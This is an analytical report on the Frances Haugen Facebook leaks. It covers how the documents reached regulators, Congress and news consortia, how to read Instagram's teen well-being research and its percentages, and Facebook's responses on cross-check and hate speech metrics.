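Going to the SEC also changed what Facebook was accused of. Haugen feared most for lives abroad, but the SEC's job is to protect investors, so her lawyers could raise ethnic violence only by arguing that Facebook had misled its shareholders about it. In that complaint they also drew on a former data scientist's warnings about political manipulation in Honduras and Azerbaijan. The data scientist was evidently Sophie Zhang, who had gathered her evidence independently of Haugen.

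Two more complaints filed by Whistleblower Aid became public in February 2022, bringing the known total to ten. They concerned misinformation about climate change and covid-19, according to The Washington Post's *Frances Haugen's lawyers accuse Facebook of misleading investors*. The lawyers alleged that false claims about the climate were easy to find on Facebook and that the company had lacked a clear policy on them. Whistleblower Network News reported that another former employee, who remained anonymous and had help from a different group, made a separate filing on 22 October 2021. That filing is sometimes confused with Haugen's.

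### The *Journal* and *60 Minutes*

By late October, the *Journal* had published 11 major articles from the documents. Its reporters could telephone the people who had written the documents, which was a valuable check because an author can explain whether a slide was only a draft or whether anyone acted on a proposal. Horwitz said that former employees felt much less bound by Facebook's non-disclosure agreements once he could tell them he had already seen their work.

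Haugen gave the *Journal* permission to publish the documents in full, but it chose not to, so readers mostly had to trust its reporters' account. She also thought it could have written more about countries where English is not the main language.

Haugen revealed her identity on *60 Minutes*. The SEC complaints had referred to her only as "our anonymous client", and Tye said her first instinct was to stay anonymous. He told her she couldn't if she wanted a public voice on policy. *60 Minutes* put her claims to Facebook, which declined an interview and sent written answers.

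CBS also published the complaints, which it had obtained from a source in Congress. Haugen told Horwitz that she had never given permission for this. The complaints covered subjects he was still preparing to write about, and other outlets rushed out what she considered superficial stories. She had given the same material to a newspaper and to officials, and could not stop a recipient from passing it on before the newspaper was ready.

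### Congress and the redacted copies

Haugen's lawyers approached the Senate subcommittee before the *Journal* series began. As Haugen recalls in her memoir, the senators had asked Facebook in August whether its research had ever found that its products could harm the mental health of children or teenagers. Horwitz obtained the company's reply and went through it with her over the phone. Facebook had written that it was "not aware of a consensus" about how much screen time is too much, which did not answer the question. Congressional staff later went through printouts with her of research that did address it. They could compare Facebook's statements with its research more precisely than most outsiders could, because Congress had put the question to Facebook in writing and had a written answer.

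The SEC received the documents unredacted. Whistleblower Aid's redaction team blacked out the names of Facebook users and junior employees in the copies for Congress, according to Morris (2021) in *How Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen became the company's worst nightmare*. An SEC investigator could therefore identify a page's author and ask to question them. Someone with a congressional copy could do this only if the author was senior or another source supplied the name.

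The Senate Commerce Committee's official record lists 17 senators as present at the subcommittee hearing on 5 October. The subcommittee had 12 members, but others from the full committee joined them. Haugen answered questions from both parties in public, and three Republican senators sent her further questions in writing. Blumenthal also entered into the record a letter from 52 attorneys general.

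Congress could publicise the documents and write new laws, but it had no quick way to act on what it heard, so Blumenthal called on the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, to investigate Facebook. He complained that five days earlier a company witness had refused to say when Facebook might decide whether to release more of its research.

### A consortium of competitors

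Two days after the hearing, Horwitz and two of his editors joined a video call at the invitation of Haugen's publicity firm. They found reporters from rival organisations on the call, and Haugen was offering those reporters redacted copies of the same documents. "This is a little awkward," said Jason Dean, one of the editors, and the *Journal*'s team left before the end. Columbia Journalism Review dates the offer to 24 October, but Deccan Herald's account of the call, which Smith checked with three participants, puts it on 7 October.

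Haugen has given two reasons for widening the group. She said she had wanted an international consortium from the start, with journalists working in other languages, and had planned to discuss it with Horwitz that summer, but the plan was delayed when her partner suffered a serious head injury. After she went public, her press team warned her that news organisations without access would resent it and "make you the story". The warning explains the American consortium better, since its members mostly published in English.

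The American group had 17 members, and a separate group in Europe had the same documents. According to *Just what are the Facebook Papers, anyway*, an Associated Press explainer in The Columbian, members attended joint briefings but did their own reporting, and agreed to publish nothing before 7 a.m. Eastern time on 25 October. The news organisations chose the date themselves, to allow time to analyse the documents and for Facebook to respond. Before publication, a Facebook executive suggested on Twitter that the arrangement was an "orchestrated 'gotcha' campaign".

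The members remained competitors. The *Journal* proposed that everyone use its name, the Facebook Files, but a *New York Times* reporter objected that this would be free advertising. One journalist suggested "The Leftovers" before most members settled on the Facebook Papers. *The Guardian*, which had published Zhang's evidence that spring, was not in the group. *The Information*, a technology publication, asked to join, but a participant said the group was not taking new members.

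The embargo failed on Friday 22 October, and accounts differ on why. According to Smith's column, a *Times* reporter told the group late that afternoon that his paper was about to publish a story on the Capitol attack. He said it drew on documents the *Times* had obtained before the consortium existed, which the rules allowed. NBC News then published its own story, and one of its reporters apologised to the others. Axios' *Scoop* (2021) reports instead that the *Journal* published a story on the attack that day, and that the consortium lifted its embargo on the documents the *Journal* had used. A *Times* reporter confirmed that version on Twitter.

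Both accounts may be partly right, since the *Journal* was not bound by the embargo and the *Times* had its own copies. But Smith had seen the group's messages from that day, and they read like a quarrel, which is hard to reconcile with an orderly joint decision. The broken embargo left Facebook less time to respond and reduced slower newsrooms' advantage, but it did not make the documents less reliable.

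That Monday, Nieman Lab cited a count of up to 40 articles from the consortium, including six from Politico. About 300 journalists eventually had access to the documents, according to Gizmodo's *We're Making the Facebook Papers Public. Here's Why and How* (2021).

### How newsrooms checked the documents

The American and European groups worked from the same photographs, so agreement between them, even across 40 articles, showed only that they had read the documents the same way. Congress and the SEC also had copies, but this did not authenticate the documents, because all the copies came from Haugen.

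Newsrooms therefore needed evidence from elsewhere. As far as is known, *The Washington Post* did the most of any consortium member. It obtained additional internal documents and interviewed dozens of current and former employees, which partly made up for the missing names. The paper also put its findings to Facebook, whose spokeswoman Dani Lever replied that they relied on selected documents that were "mischaracterized and devoid of any context", but did not call any of the documents fake. The *Times*'s earlier copies would be useful corroboration if they came from another employee, but the *Times* did not tell the group who had supplied them.

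These checks were better at confirming that documents were authentic than at establishing their context. Cameron and Wodinsky wrote that their newsroom, Gizmodo, expected a new batch of documents each day and knew nothing about the contents in advance. A reporter who found an alarming memo in one batch could not know whether a later batch would contain the reply. The embargo was supposed to give everyone time to analyse the documents fully, but documents were still arriving when the first stories came out.

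### State officials and European parliaments

By mid-October 2021, Tye's team had also given some of the SEC documents to the attorneys general of California, Massachusetts, Vermont, Nebraska and Tennessee. GigaLaw's *Lawyers for Facebook Whistleblower Share Documents with State Officials* (2021) reports that the lawyers hoped these states would help impose limits on Facebook. The SEC could have shared the documents with the states but did not have to. State attorneys general enforce consumer protection laws, so they could examine whether Facebook had misled its users without having to show any effect on investors.

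Haugen gave evidence to the British Parliament on 25 October, the day the Facebook Papers appeared. She later appeared before the European Parliament and the French Senate and National Assembly. These bodies mainly wanted her expert help with legislation. AIWI says her evidence contributed to the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, which impose safety duties on large platforms. Both were already well advanced when she arrived, so she could have influenced their details and the political support for them, but not the decision to legislate.

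The parliaments could question her, but they could not independently check internal documents from a company in California. The American protections Tye described covered her reports to the SEC and Congress, and he did not mention foreign legislatures.

### Opening the documents to the public

In November 2021, when only officials and selected journalists had the documents, Gizmodo announced that it would publish as many as possible, as quickly as possible. It recruited six outside reviewers, most of them academics who studied technology, and planned to have local experts read anything about other countries. Gizmodo was concerned about privacy, and also that the full text of documents describing how Facebook detected propaganda might give "criminals and spies" a guide to avoiding detection.

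The review was slow. Gizmodo had promised instructions for readers "in the coming days", but it did not release the first 28 documents until April 2022. Cameron and colleagues' log runs to June 2023, and its entries total 180 documents, at most 14 percent of the more than 1,300 they said Haugen had shared. They had started with the documents that needed the least redaction, so the ones they held back were probably among the most sensitive.

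Harvard's FBarchive took even longer to open but contains much more. The Public Interest Tech Lab let some researchers use it from May 2023. According to GIJN, anyone with a free account has been able to search it since 18 October 2023, a little over two years after the *Journal*'s first story. New America's *Meta's Missteps* says the archive was still worth building after so much coverage because the press had left out many details of how Facebook handled hate speech and false information, and because much of the collection consists of staff conversations that are hard to summarise in a news story.

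Harvard consulted Meta before opening the archive. Fortune (2023) reports that the company asked for more than 800 redactions and the university made about 160, nearly all to remove names of junior employees or people outside the company. Joan Donovan, a disinformation researcher in a dispute with Harvard over her departure, said the result was much less open and ambitious than she had wanted. But Harvard rejected about four-fifths of Meta's requests, which suggests that the company did not control what readers could see. The requests are also further evidence that the documents are genuine, since Meta would have had little reason to review roughly 20,000 images for redactions if it could have shown they were forged.

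## The Instagram research on teenagers and Facebook's answer to it

The *Journal* published *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) on 14 September 2021, the second day of the Facebook Files. The article reported that Facebook's researchers had repeatedly found Instagram, the photo-sharing app the company had bought in 2012, harmful to a sizable share of its young users, above all teenage girls. Facebook replied three times in the next 15 days. In the last reply it published two of the disputed slide decks, so anyone could compare the article with the research.

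### Five studies

The research the *Journal* eventually published includes five studies of well-being. Fairplay, which was campaigning against a version of Instagram for children, summarises their methods in *Research on Instagram and teens*.

| Study | Date | Who took part | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teen Mental Health Deep Dive | October 2019 | 2,503 users and a separate group of 40 teenagers, in the US and UK | Online survey; focus groups, with eight follow-up calls |
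| Hard Life Moments | November 2019 | 22,410 users, teenagers and adults, in six countries | Survey |
| Teen girls and body image | March 2020 | 15 people in a focus group and 10 who kept diaries, in the US | Discussion, five-day diaries, seven interviews |
| Social comparison | March and April 2020 | About 100,000 users in nine countries | Survey combined with records of what users saw |
| Appearance-based comparison | February 2021 | 50,590 users in ten countries | Survey |

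Social comparison means judging one's worth against other people's looks, wealth or success. A sixth deck, from March 2021, covered whether teenagers were joining Instagram and Facebook and staying there.

The two studies from 2019 produced the best-known figures. For the Deep Dive, Instagram's staff surveyed teenagers who used the app at least once a month. The staff gave the teenagers a list of feelings, such as being lonely or not being attractive, and asked which ones they had experienced in the past month. One item was "Feeling like you wanted to kill yourself". The staff then asked those who had ticked at least one feeling whether any of those feelings had started on Instagram.

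The researchers also talked for about two hours with groups of teenagers aged 13 to 17 in London and Los Angeles. Fitton, Read and Thompson (2022), in *Understanding Instagram's Deep Dive into Teen Mental Health*, infer from the slides that the researchers looked for participants who had experienced problems such as poor body image, low mood or loneliness, though the slides do not give exact criteria.

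Hard Life Moments covered 22 kinds of difficulty, including poor sleep, money worries and dissatisfaction with one's body. Each user answered yes or no to whether they had experienced each of six of these, chosen at random, in the past 30 days, on or off Instagram. Users who said yes to at least one then answered further questions about a single problem. According to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, one of these questions was whether Instagram had made the problem a lot better, a little better, a little worse or a lot worse, or had made no difference.

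Even the list of countries is uncertain. Marsden (2021), in *The Facebook Files on Instagram harms*, names Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan, Turkey and the United States. Fairplay, which found the slide difficult to read, names France and Mexico instead of Brazil.

### What the percentages were percentages of

The most quoted line in the article came from a Hard Life Moments slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Only girls who had already reported a body image problem got the survey's question about Instagram. Fewer than 150 girls across the six countries answered it, so fewer than 50 said Instagram made the problem worse. Even if they had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been more than seven percentage points either way.

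The *Journal* gave a second figure, from a March 2020 presentation, which said that 32 percent of teenage girls reported that Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. The small study of body image that month could not have produced such a percentage. The figure probably came from Hard Life Moments, a survey that Instagram's researchers had shared four months earlier. In the breakdown that Facebook later published for that survey, 22 percent of girls with body image problems said Instagram made them feel better and 45.5 percent said it made no difference, which leaves 32.5 percent. "One in three" and "32 percent" are therefore almost certainly the same result rather than two separate findings.

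The figures on suicidal thoughts come from the Deep Dive. The *Journal* reported that among teenagers who had such thoughts, 13 percent of British users and 6 percent of American users traced them to Instagram. In its notes on this deck, Facebook said that the percentages represented 16 people. If that is right, roughly 120 to 270 of the teenagers surveyed in the two countries together had such thoughts. The 16 people were about 0.6 percent of everyone who took the survey, which Facebook rounded up to "about 1%".

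Facebook also pointed out that the chart left out teenagers who had experienced problems but said none had started on Instagram. It estimated that this omission alone roughly doubled the percentages. The shares among all teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts would then have been nearer 3 percent in the United States and 6 or 7 percent in Britain. The *Journal* had described the group behind the percentages as the slide did, or nearly so, but its figures were still about double what they should have been. The error was in the original research, and a reporter who had only the slide could easily have missed it.

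Other writers left out the base for the percentages altogether. A news report carried by the Association for Psychological Science attributed the thoughts to 13 percent of the British teenagers surveyed. Fairplay's summary did much the same, while disputing Facebook's complaint of misrepresentation. The New York radio station WNYC titled a phone-in *Instagram Is Toxic for 1 in 3 Teens*, which also left out the word "girls".

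### The same answers with two denominators

Suppose that 1,000 teenage girls use Instagram and that 500 of them have a body image problem. (The true proportion is unknown, but Fairplay reports that over half of all users in Hard Life Moments had one.) Of the 500, 160 say Instagram made the problem worse, 110 say Instagram made it better and 230 say Instagram made no difference. The 160 who say "worse" are 32 percent of the girls with the problem and 16 percent of all the girls.

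In general:

**share of all girls = share with the problem × share of those girls who say "worse"**

| Girls with the problem, out of 1,000 (illustrative) | Girls who say "worse" | Share of girls with the problem | Share of all girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 96 | 32% | 9.6% |
| 500 | 160 | 32% | 16% |
| 700 | 224 | 32% | 22.4% |

The headline figure is 32 percent in every row, so readers cannot work out how many girls are affected unless they also know how common the problem is.

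The right denominator depends on the purpose. A designer who wants to help girls who dislike their bodies should use the first, while a legislator who wants to know how many girls say they are worse off should use the second. The second gives a smaller percentage, but that could still be many girls, since the *Journal* put Instagram's daily teenage users at about 22 million in the United States alone.

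### Facebook's three replies

Nick Clegg, Facebook's vice president of global affairs, answered the whole series on 18 September in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021). He accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of quoting selectively from "leaked material". He denied that Facebook systematically ignored inconvenient results from its own research. He argued that a company has to weigh a researcher's proposal against other considerations, and that choosing not to adopt it is different from ignoring it. On teenagers, he wrote that scientists had not settled the question and that it would be more worrying if Facebook did no such research. He gave no figures from the Instagram studies.

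Eight days later, Facebook's head of research published the figures in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), responding to the article's claims one by one. Her main point was that on 11 of 12 problems, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram made it better than said it made it worse. The exception was body image. She also objected that the "one in three" figure applied only to girls with body image problems, which she said was "not explicit in the Journal's reporting". That was unfair to the article's text, which had described the slide as "summarizing research about teen girls who experience the issues". It was a fairer criticism of the headline, and of the slide, where Facebook's own staff had left out the qualification.

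By then Facebook was under pressure to release the research. It had paused its work on Instagram for children, and its head of safety was about to appear before a Senate subcommittee, according to Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health*. On 29 September, the day before that hearing, Facebook gave Congress the Deep Dive and Hard Life Moments slide decks, then published them with a note beside each slide. The *Journal* responded by publishing both decks and four more, according to TechYes' *This is Facebook's internal research on the mental health effects of Instagram*.

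Facebook had never seriously contested that the slides were genuine. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had told the *Journal* before the first article, "I'm actually very proud of this research." Facebook's annotated decks removed any remaining doubt, so the two sides could now argue only about what the research meant. The company gave the month its staff had shared each deck and explained how they had calculated the charts.

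In the notes, Facebook repeatedly criticised its own researchers. It called the causal language in the "one in three" headline "myopic" and said that the subtitle might be sensationalising the result. It pointed out a chart whose axis stopped at 4 on a five-point scale, which made scores look closer to the maximum, and another on which someone had swapped the figures for self-harm and suicide. Many of these corrections are useful, and few outsiders could have made them. But Facebook wrote them two years after the research, the day before a Senate hearing. In places it contradicted the researchers about the purpose of their own work. One note begins "Contrary to the objectives stated in this slide" and says the study was designed to understand users' perceptions. The researchers' own statement from 2019 deserves more weight on that point.

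### How well the objections hold up

Facebook was right that some of the samples were very small. The claim that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression was based on focus groups totaling 40 people. The slide described this reaction as "unprompted and consistent across all groups", but Facebook's notes quote a discussion guide that told the interviewers to ask how social media might make someone's mental health worse. The teenagers may have raised the subject before the interviewers asked. Even so, "unprompted" overstates how spontaneous the reaction was, because the participants were selected largely for having these problems.

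The objection is much weaker against the surveys that Facebook did not release. In the February 2021 survey of 50,590 people, 37 percent of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts on Instagram that made them feel worse about their bodies or appearance. Nearly half said they often or always compared their appearance with other people's. These percentages are of all the teenage girls in the survey, so the argument about denominators does not apply either. The answers are still users' own opinions, and Fairplay notes that the deck does not explain how Facebook carried out the survey. Among users of every age, 26 percent often or always saw posts that made them feel worse, and 23 percent saw ones that made them feel better. But anyone who read only the two decks on Facebook's website would have underestimated the evidence.

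The samples were also unrepresentative. Facebook sent the Deep Dive survey only to accounts with a current email address, and it did not adjust the Hard Life Moments results for nonresponse. The company implied that this made the problem look bigger than it was, which is true of the focus groups and of any chart that omitted unaffected users. But both surveys covered only people still on Instagram, so they missed any girls who had deleted the app because it made them miserable, and Facebook could not tell from these data how many there were.

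Raychoudhury's point that more girls reported help than harm is correct for the answers she published.

| Problem that the girls reported | Instagram made it better | No difference | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13%* |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5%* |

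*Calculated by subtracting the two published percentages from 100.

Most of this table would have surprised a reader of the *Journal*'s headline, and the loneliness figures in particular deserved more attention than they got. The article did say that, according to the research, most teenagers could manage the effects of negative comparison and the pleasure of using the app could outweigh them. But it included none of the numbers in the table's second column.

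Still, counting 11 problems against one treats them as interchangeable. Instagram may well comfort a lonely girl and make another girl hate her body, and the first effect does not cancel the second. Raychoudhury also made the body image result look milder by combining two groups, writing that a majority of the girls said Instagram either made things better or had no impact. Those groups made up 67.5 percent of the girls, but 78 percent said Instagram either made things worse or had no impact. Elsewhere she wrote that teenagers were "roughly 3 times" more likely to say the app made them feel better about their lives than worse. The American numbers in her footnote are 346 and 137, a ratio of about two and a half.

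A deeper problem for Facebook is that the favourable answers came from the same people, through the same questions, as the unfavourable ones. A girl who cannot reliably judge whether Instagram worsened her body image cannot reliably judge whether it relieved her loneliness either. Facebook's annotators wrote that the positive answers were not causal and "should not be over-interpreted, but they should not be ignored", a sensible rule that applies equally to the negative answers.

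The last objection, that the studies were not designed to detect cause and effect, is correct. Two Facebook researchers, whom the company made available for the original article, had told the *Journal* that the causality of some findings was unclear and that some samples were small. The *Journal* put those remarks far down in a long story and wrote in the headline that Facebook "knows" Instagram is toxic.

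### What psychologists made of the research

Independent psychologists were mostly unimpressed by the studies. Andrew Przybylski of the Oxford Internet Institute called them "scoping research", meaning work done before a proper study, and said much of it would not pass as a bachelor's thesis. He told Hamilton, in *Meta's leaked internal research on child and teen mental health*, that nobody would decide whether smoking is healthy by asking smokers for their opinion. He objected to treating the slides as proof that Instagram harms teenagers, though he did not rule out that it does.

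In NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think about teens* (2021), Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, said that relying on teenagers' opinions is a particular problem because they constantly hear from adults and the media that social media is bad for them. Most say it harms them when researchers ask, but when Odgers and her co-authors compared about 2,100 young people's use of technology with several measures of well-being, they found almost no connection apart from a small increase in behaviour problems. If she is right, many of the girls in Facebook's surveys may have repeated what they had heard.

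The same report described a nationally representative survey by Vicky Rideout, an independent researcher. Forty-three percent of respondents said social media usually made them feel better when they were depressed, stressed or anxious, and 17 percent said it made them feel worse. Her sample was better than Facebook's, and she used a recognised scale to measure depression, but these figures, like Facebook's, are self-reports. Her more interesting finding was a small group of severely depressed teenagers for whom social media seemed to matter more, for better and for worse. An average across all teenagers could easily hide a serious effect on such a group. NPR disclosed that Facebook was one of its financial supporters and employed the reporter's husband, though the researchers' criticisms do not depend on either fact.

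The comparison with tobacco, which Blumenthal had made even before Haugen testified, was weak. In UnHerd's *Is social media really damaging for teenage girls?*, the psychologist Stuart Ritchie compared Facebook's surveys with the research that cigarette companies had kept secret. The companies' scientists had painted tar on the backs of mice, which developed tumours, and had varied the strength of cigarettes to see whether symptoms changed, whereas Facebook had asked teenagers how they felt. Ritchie added that teenagers whose mental health is already getting worse may spend more time on Instagram as a result, which would produce a link between Instagram use and poor mental health even if the app did no harm.

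Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, had used the tobacco comparison in the *Journal* to make a different point, about candour. She said that anyone who thought a cigarette company should have been more truthful about cancer should want Facebook to be more open about depression among girls. A company can lack candour about weak evidence as well as strong, but Twenge assumed there was a link to depression, which Przybylski and Odgers doubted.

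Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, also relied on research from outside Facebook. They had collected 13 experiments in which participants cut back on social media, eight of which showed a statistically significant improvement in mental health. Ritchie replied that the studies differed too much in quality and method for tallying their results to be meaningful, and that few if any had involved teenagers of the relevant age. The evidence for harm to body image was somewhat better. Wagstaff's *Whistleblowing Facebook* cites research in which women rated their own attractiveness lower after looking at idealised faces and bodies on Instagram.

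Part of the disagreement was about how much proof a government needs before acting. In *The Dangerous Experiment on Teen Girls*, Haidt argued that waiting for proof beyond reasonable doubt might mean waiting forever, and that the balance of the evidence already justified action. A reader can accept both this argument and Przybylski's assessment of the slides.

More than 300 people signed *An Open Letter to Mr. Mark Zuckerberg*, which Przybylski helped write. Hamilton reports that they called on Meta to let independent scientists examine its research on mental health. The signatories wrote that nothing in the leaks suggested social media causes suicide or mental illness, and that the company's methods fell short of what such serious subjects require. The criticism of its methods was awkward for Facebook because it had defended itself by stressing how rough its research was, while also using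 that research to decide how to protect children.

### What the company knew

The slides are strong evidence of what Facebook's researchers had told their colleagues, whether or not the girls in the research were right about the cause of their distress. By November 2019 the researchers had reported that, among the girls they asked who had body image problems, about a third blamed Instagram for making them worse. In March 2020 they warned that parts of the app "exacerbate each other to create a perfect storm". The *Journal* reported that top executives had reviewed the research and that staff had cited it in a presentation to Zuckerberg that year.

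Facebook also treated the findings as good enough to act on. In its notes, it said Hard Life Moments had led it to conclude that body image and social comparison were important issues for users. It listed changes that it said had followed from internal research, including help for people struggling with body image and a way to report posts about eating disorders. These changes count against the accusation that Facebook ignored its researchers, but they also make it harder to dismiss the research as too rough to mean anything.

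In public, the company's leaders were much more reassuring. Haidt visited Facebook's headquarters in January 2020, two months after researchers had shared the "one in three" slide. Mosseri and his staff briefed him on their efforts to reduce bullying and social pressure, but by his account nobody suggested that internal research had shown a problem. In March 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress that the research he had seen showed social apps could benefit mental health. When a member asked him about a link with children's declining mental health, he answered, "I don't think that the research is conclusive on that," as NPR reported. Two months later Mosseri told reporters that the effects on teenagers were probably "quite small".

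Each of these statements is defensible. The research was inconclusive, and Facebook's surveys included many positive answers. But a small average effect is compatible with a large effect on a minority, and the leaders left out that their own staff had identified such a minority. Raychoudhury said it was inaccurate to imply that Facebook had been hiding the research, and pointed out that the company had publicly discussed the good and bad sides of social media for more than a decade. But when Blumenthal and Blackburn asked for the studies in August 2021, Facebook sent none and told them it kept its internal research confidential so that employees could speak frankly.

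Establishing whether Instagram caused the harm would take an experiment in which researchers change what some users see and compare them with others. The closest example in the slides is the trial of Project Daisy, which hid likes. It did not improve overall well-being, although Fairplay's summary mentions a drop of about 2 percent in negative social comparison. The trial tested a single feature, so it cannot settle whether the app as a whole is harmful. Ritchie pointed out that Facebook could run much larger experiments with willing participants and follow them for months or years. Fairplay's summary of the six decks mentions no such experiment.

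## Facebook's answers to the other documents and to Haugen herself

Facebook published two of its Instagram slide decks, with notes. It answered most of the other Haugen documents with general statements and statistics it chose itself, so outsiders could seldom check its replies against the disputed documents. Outsiders learned the most about cross-check, because a panel Facebook had created to review its decisions demanded an explanation.

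### Cross-check and the Oversight Board

The first article in the Facebook Files was about cross-check, or XCheck. When Facebook judged that an ordinary user's post broke its rules, it normally took the post down. If the user was on a cross-check list, the post stayed up until someone had looked at it again. The *Journal* reported that the programme had grown to at least 5.8 million users in 2020. It also reported that staff had found in an internal review the year before that up to 90 percent of reports about such accounts got no review. Some employees thought that "whitelisting", or exempting accounts from enforcement, was "not publicly defensible".

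The Oversight Board hears appeals against Facebook's decisions on individual posts and advises the company on policy. It first learned of cross-check while considering Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump, when it asked whether his account had gone through ordinary moderation. In its May 2021 decision, it recommended that Facebook publish the error rates of cross-check and of its normal procedures. Facebook declined, saying it could not make the comparison because its systems were not designed to review "the small number of decisions" that went through cross-check.

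The *Journal*'s article made that phrase hard to defend. Facebook briefed the Board on 22 September. A month later, in its *transparency reports Q4 2020, Q1 & Q2 2021*, the Board concluded that the Facebook team responsible for giving it information had "not been fully forthcoming on cross-check". The Board called Facebook's failure to mention the programme when it referred the Trump case unacceptable, since the company had specifically asked for advice about political leaders. Facebook had generally answered the Board's questions, responding fully to 130 of the 156 it received about the Board's early cases.

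At the briefing, Facebook admitted that it should not have written "small number". It said it completed fewer than 10,000 cross-check reviews a day on average. The company later put its daily enforcement attempts at about 100 million, so those reviews were at most about 0.01 percent of the total. The phrase was accurate as a proportion, but the Board could not tell from it that the programme covered millions of influential users.

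Haugen had accused Facebook of repeatedly lying to the Board, but the Board did not make that accusation itself. It acknowledged that it had never directly asked how large the programme was, and that Facebook's answer in the Trump case matched an article the company had published in 2018. The Board's findings support the charge that Facebook gave incomplete and misleading answers, but they do not establish that anyone lied.

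Facebook also disputed the *Journal*'s 90 percent figure, though it rarely challenged numbers from the Haugen documents. It told the Board that the figure came from an analysis of "anecdotal cases", done by staff to look for gaps, and fell short of its usual standard for public statistics. It said its moderators were now reviewing 84 percent of the flagged posts from accounts in the programme. The challenge is legitimate, but a review rate for 2021 cannot refute an estimate from 2019. The Board asked to see the earlier research.

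Facebook's description of whitelisting changed within a month. At the September briefing, it denied exempting any account from its rules. But in its *Policy Advisory Opinion Request* (2021) to the Board, Facebook acknowledged that staff had sometimes used the cross-check lists to intervene in other enforcement systems, a practice it called "allow-listing". Facebook also confirmed that it had given some users 12 to 48 hours to delete an offending post themselves to avoid a penalty. Until September 2020, most employees could add an account to the lists.

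These admissions are strong corroboration because they came from the company and did not depend on Haugen. The same document also gives some support to Facebook's claim that it was already reforming the programme, because it shows that the company had ended the grace period for deleting posts in May 2021, four months before the *Journal*'s article.

### The Board's later opinion

The Oversight Board spent more than a year on the request. It asked Meta 74 questions, and Meta answered 58 fully, 11 partly and five not at all. The Board published its conclusions in December 2022 in *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*.

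The Board found that, with the extra reviews, a final decision on a flagged post from a listed account took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. One item waited 222 days. Meta told the Board that a post gets most of its views soon after it goes up, so many people would see a harmful post before the company took it down.

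The footballer Neymar, one of the *Journal*'s examples, had posted a video containing intimate images of another person without consent. According to an internal review quoted by *The Guardian*, users viewed the video 56 million times before Facebook removed it. Meta blamed a backlog for the delay. After the Board pressed it, the company disclosed that it had only removed the content, although it would normally have disabled the account. Meta later signed a deal with Neymar to stream games on Facebook. The Board mentioned the deal but did not claim that it explained the leniency.

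The Board also learned more about whitelisting, which Meta by then called "technical corrections". These automatically blocked particular penalties for particular accounts, about a thousand times a day. Meta conceded that several teams had sometimes applied different corrections to the same account, which then escaped many kinds of enforcement. It said this happened by accident, because the teams coordinated poorly. That may be true, but the accounts were still largely exempt, as the internal documents had indicated.

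Facebook had always said that cross-check existed to prevent mistakes, and the Board's data partly support this. Reviewers reversed between 30 and 90 percent of the initial findings against listed accounts, depending on the period. In a newer branch of the programme, which used an algorithm to select posts regardless of who wrote them, they reversed 70 to 80 percent. The programme therefore saved many posts that broke no rules. However, Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether the final decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

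The Board was less convinced by Meta's claim that cross-check protected human rights, and found the program "more directly structured and calibrated to satisfy business concerns". The United States and Canada had 9 percent of Facebook's monthly users but produced 42 percent of the content reviewed through the lists. When deciding whom to list, Meta considered how senior an executive would have to deal with the consequences of a mistake. In a 2021 NPR interview quoted by WHYY, Horwitz had similarly said the system's premise was "to never publicly tangle with anyone who is influential enough to do you harm".

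The Board was only a partly independent check, because it relied on Meta's description of how the programme worked. It repeatedly asked for the list of protected accounts, and Meta refused on privacy grounds. Nearly five months after the first request, Meta supplied a table of basic characteristics. For a quarter of the Instagram accounts on the list, the table showed little more than that they existed. The Board could confirm that Meta gave some users better treatment but could not find out exactly who they were.

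Meta accepted 11 of the Oversight Board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part, rejected five and was still assessing one, according to a March 2023 update to Clegg (2021), *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*. It agreed to separate accounts listed for business reasons from those listed for human rights reasons "wherever possible". It rejected a proposal to let users apply for protection, arguing that people would try to game the process.

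### Hate speech removed and hate speech seen

Facebook's internal estimates of how much hate speech it removed were narrower than most public discussion suggested. According to Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carried the opening of the *Journal*'s article, a senior engineer wrote in mid-2019 that automated systems removed posts responsible for 2 percent of the views of hate speech on Facebook. He thought it would be very hard to get beyond 10 to 20 percent in the short to medium term. In March 2021, another team put the figure at 3 to 5 percent.

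These are shares of views, which can differ greatly from shares of posts, and they cover what the automated systems removed. When the systems flagged a post as possible hate speech but without enough certainty to delete it, Facebook showed it to fewer people. Haugen's lawyers presented the later estimate as a share of all hate speech. The Next Web (2021) wrote that the company "takes action on only 3-5% of hate", which a reader could easily take to include every measure Facebook used.

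Guy Rosen, the company's vice president of integrity, based his reply on that difference. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021), he argued that Facebook should be judged on the prevalence of hate speech, meaning its share of content views, rather than on removals. He put prevalence at 0.05 percent and said it had fallen by almost half over the previous three quarters. He also defended the high threshold for automatic deletion, arguing that a less cautious system would remove posts by people describing or condemning abuse they had received.

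| Measure | How Facebook calculated it | Figure in 2021 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Views of hate speech ÷ views of all content | 0.05% | Which users and countries saw the most |
| Share removed automatically | Hate speech views from posts the systems removed ÷ all hate speech views | 3–5% | Posts that Facebook showed to fewer people |
| Proactive rate | Removed posts that Facebook found before users reported them ÷ all removed posts | Over 97% | Hate speech that Facebook never removed |

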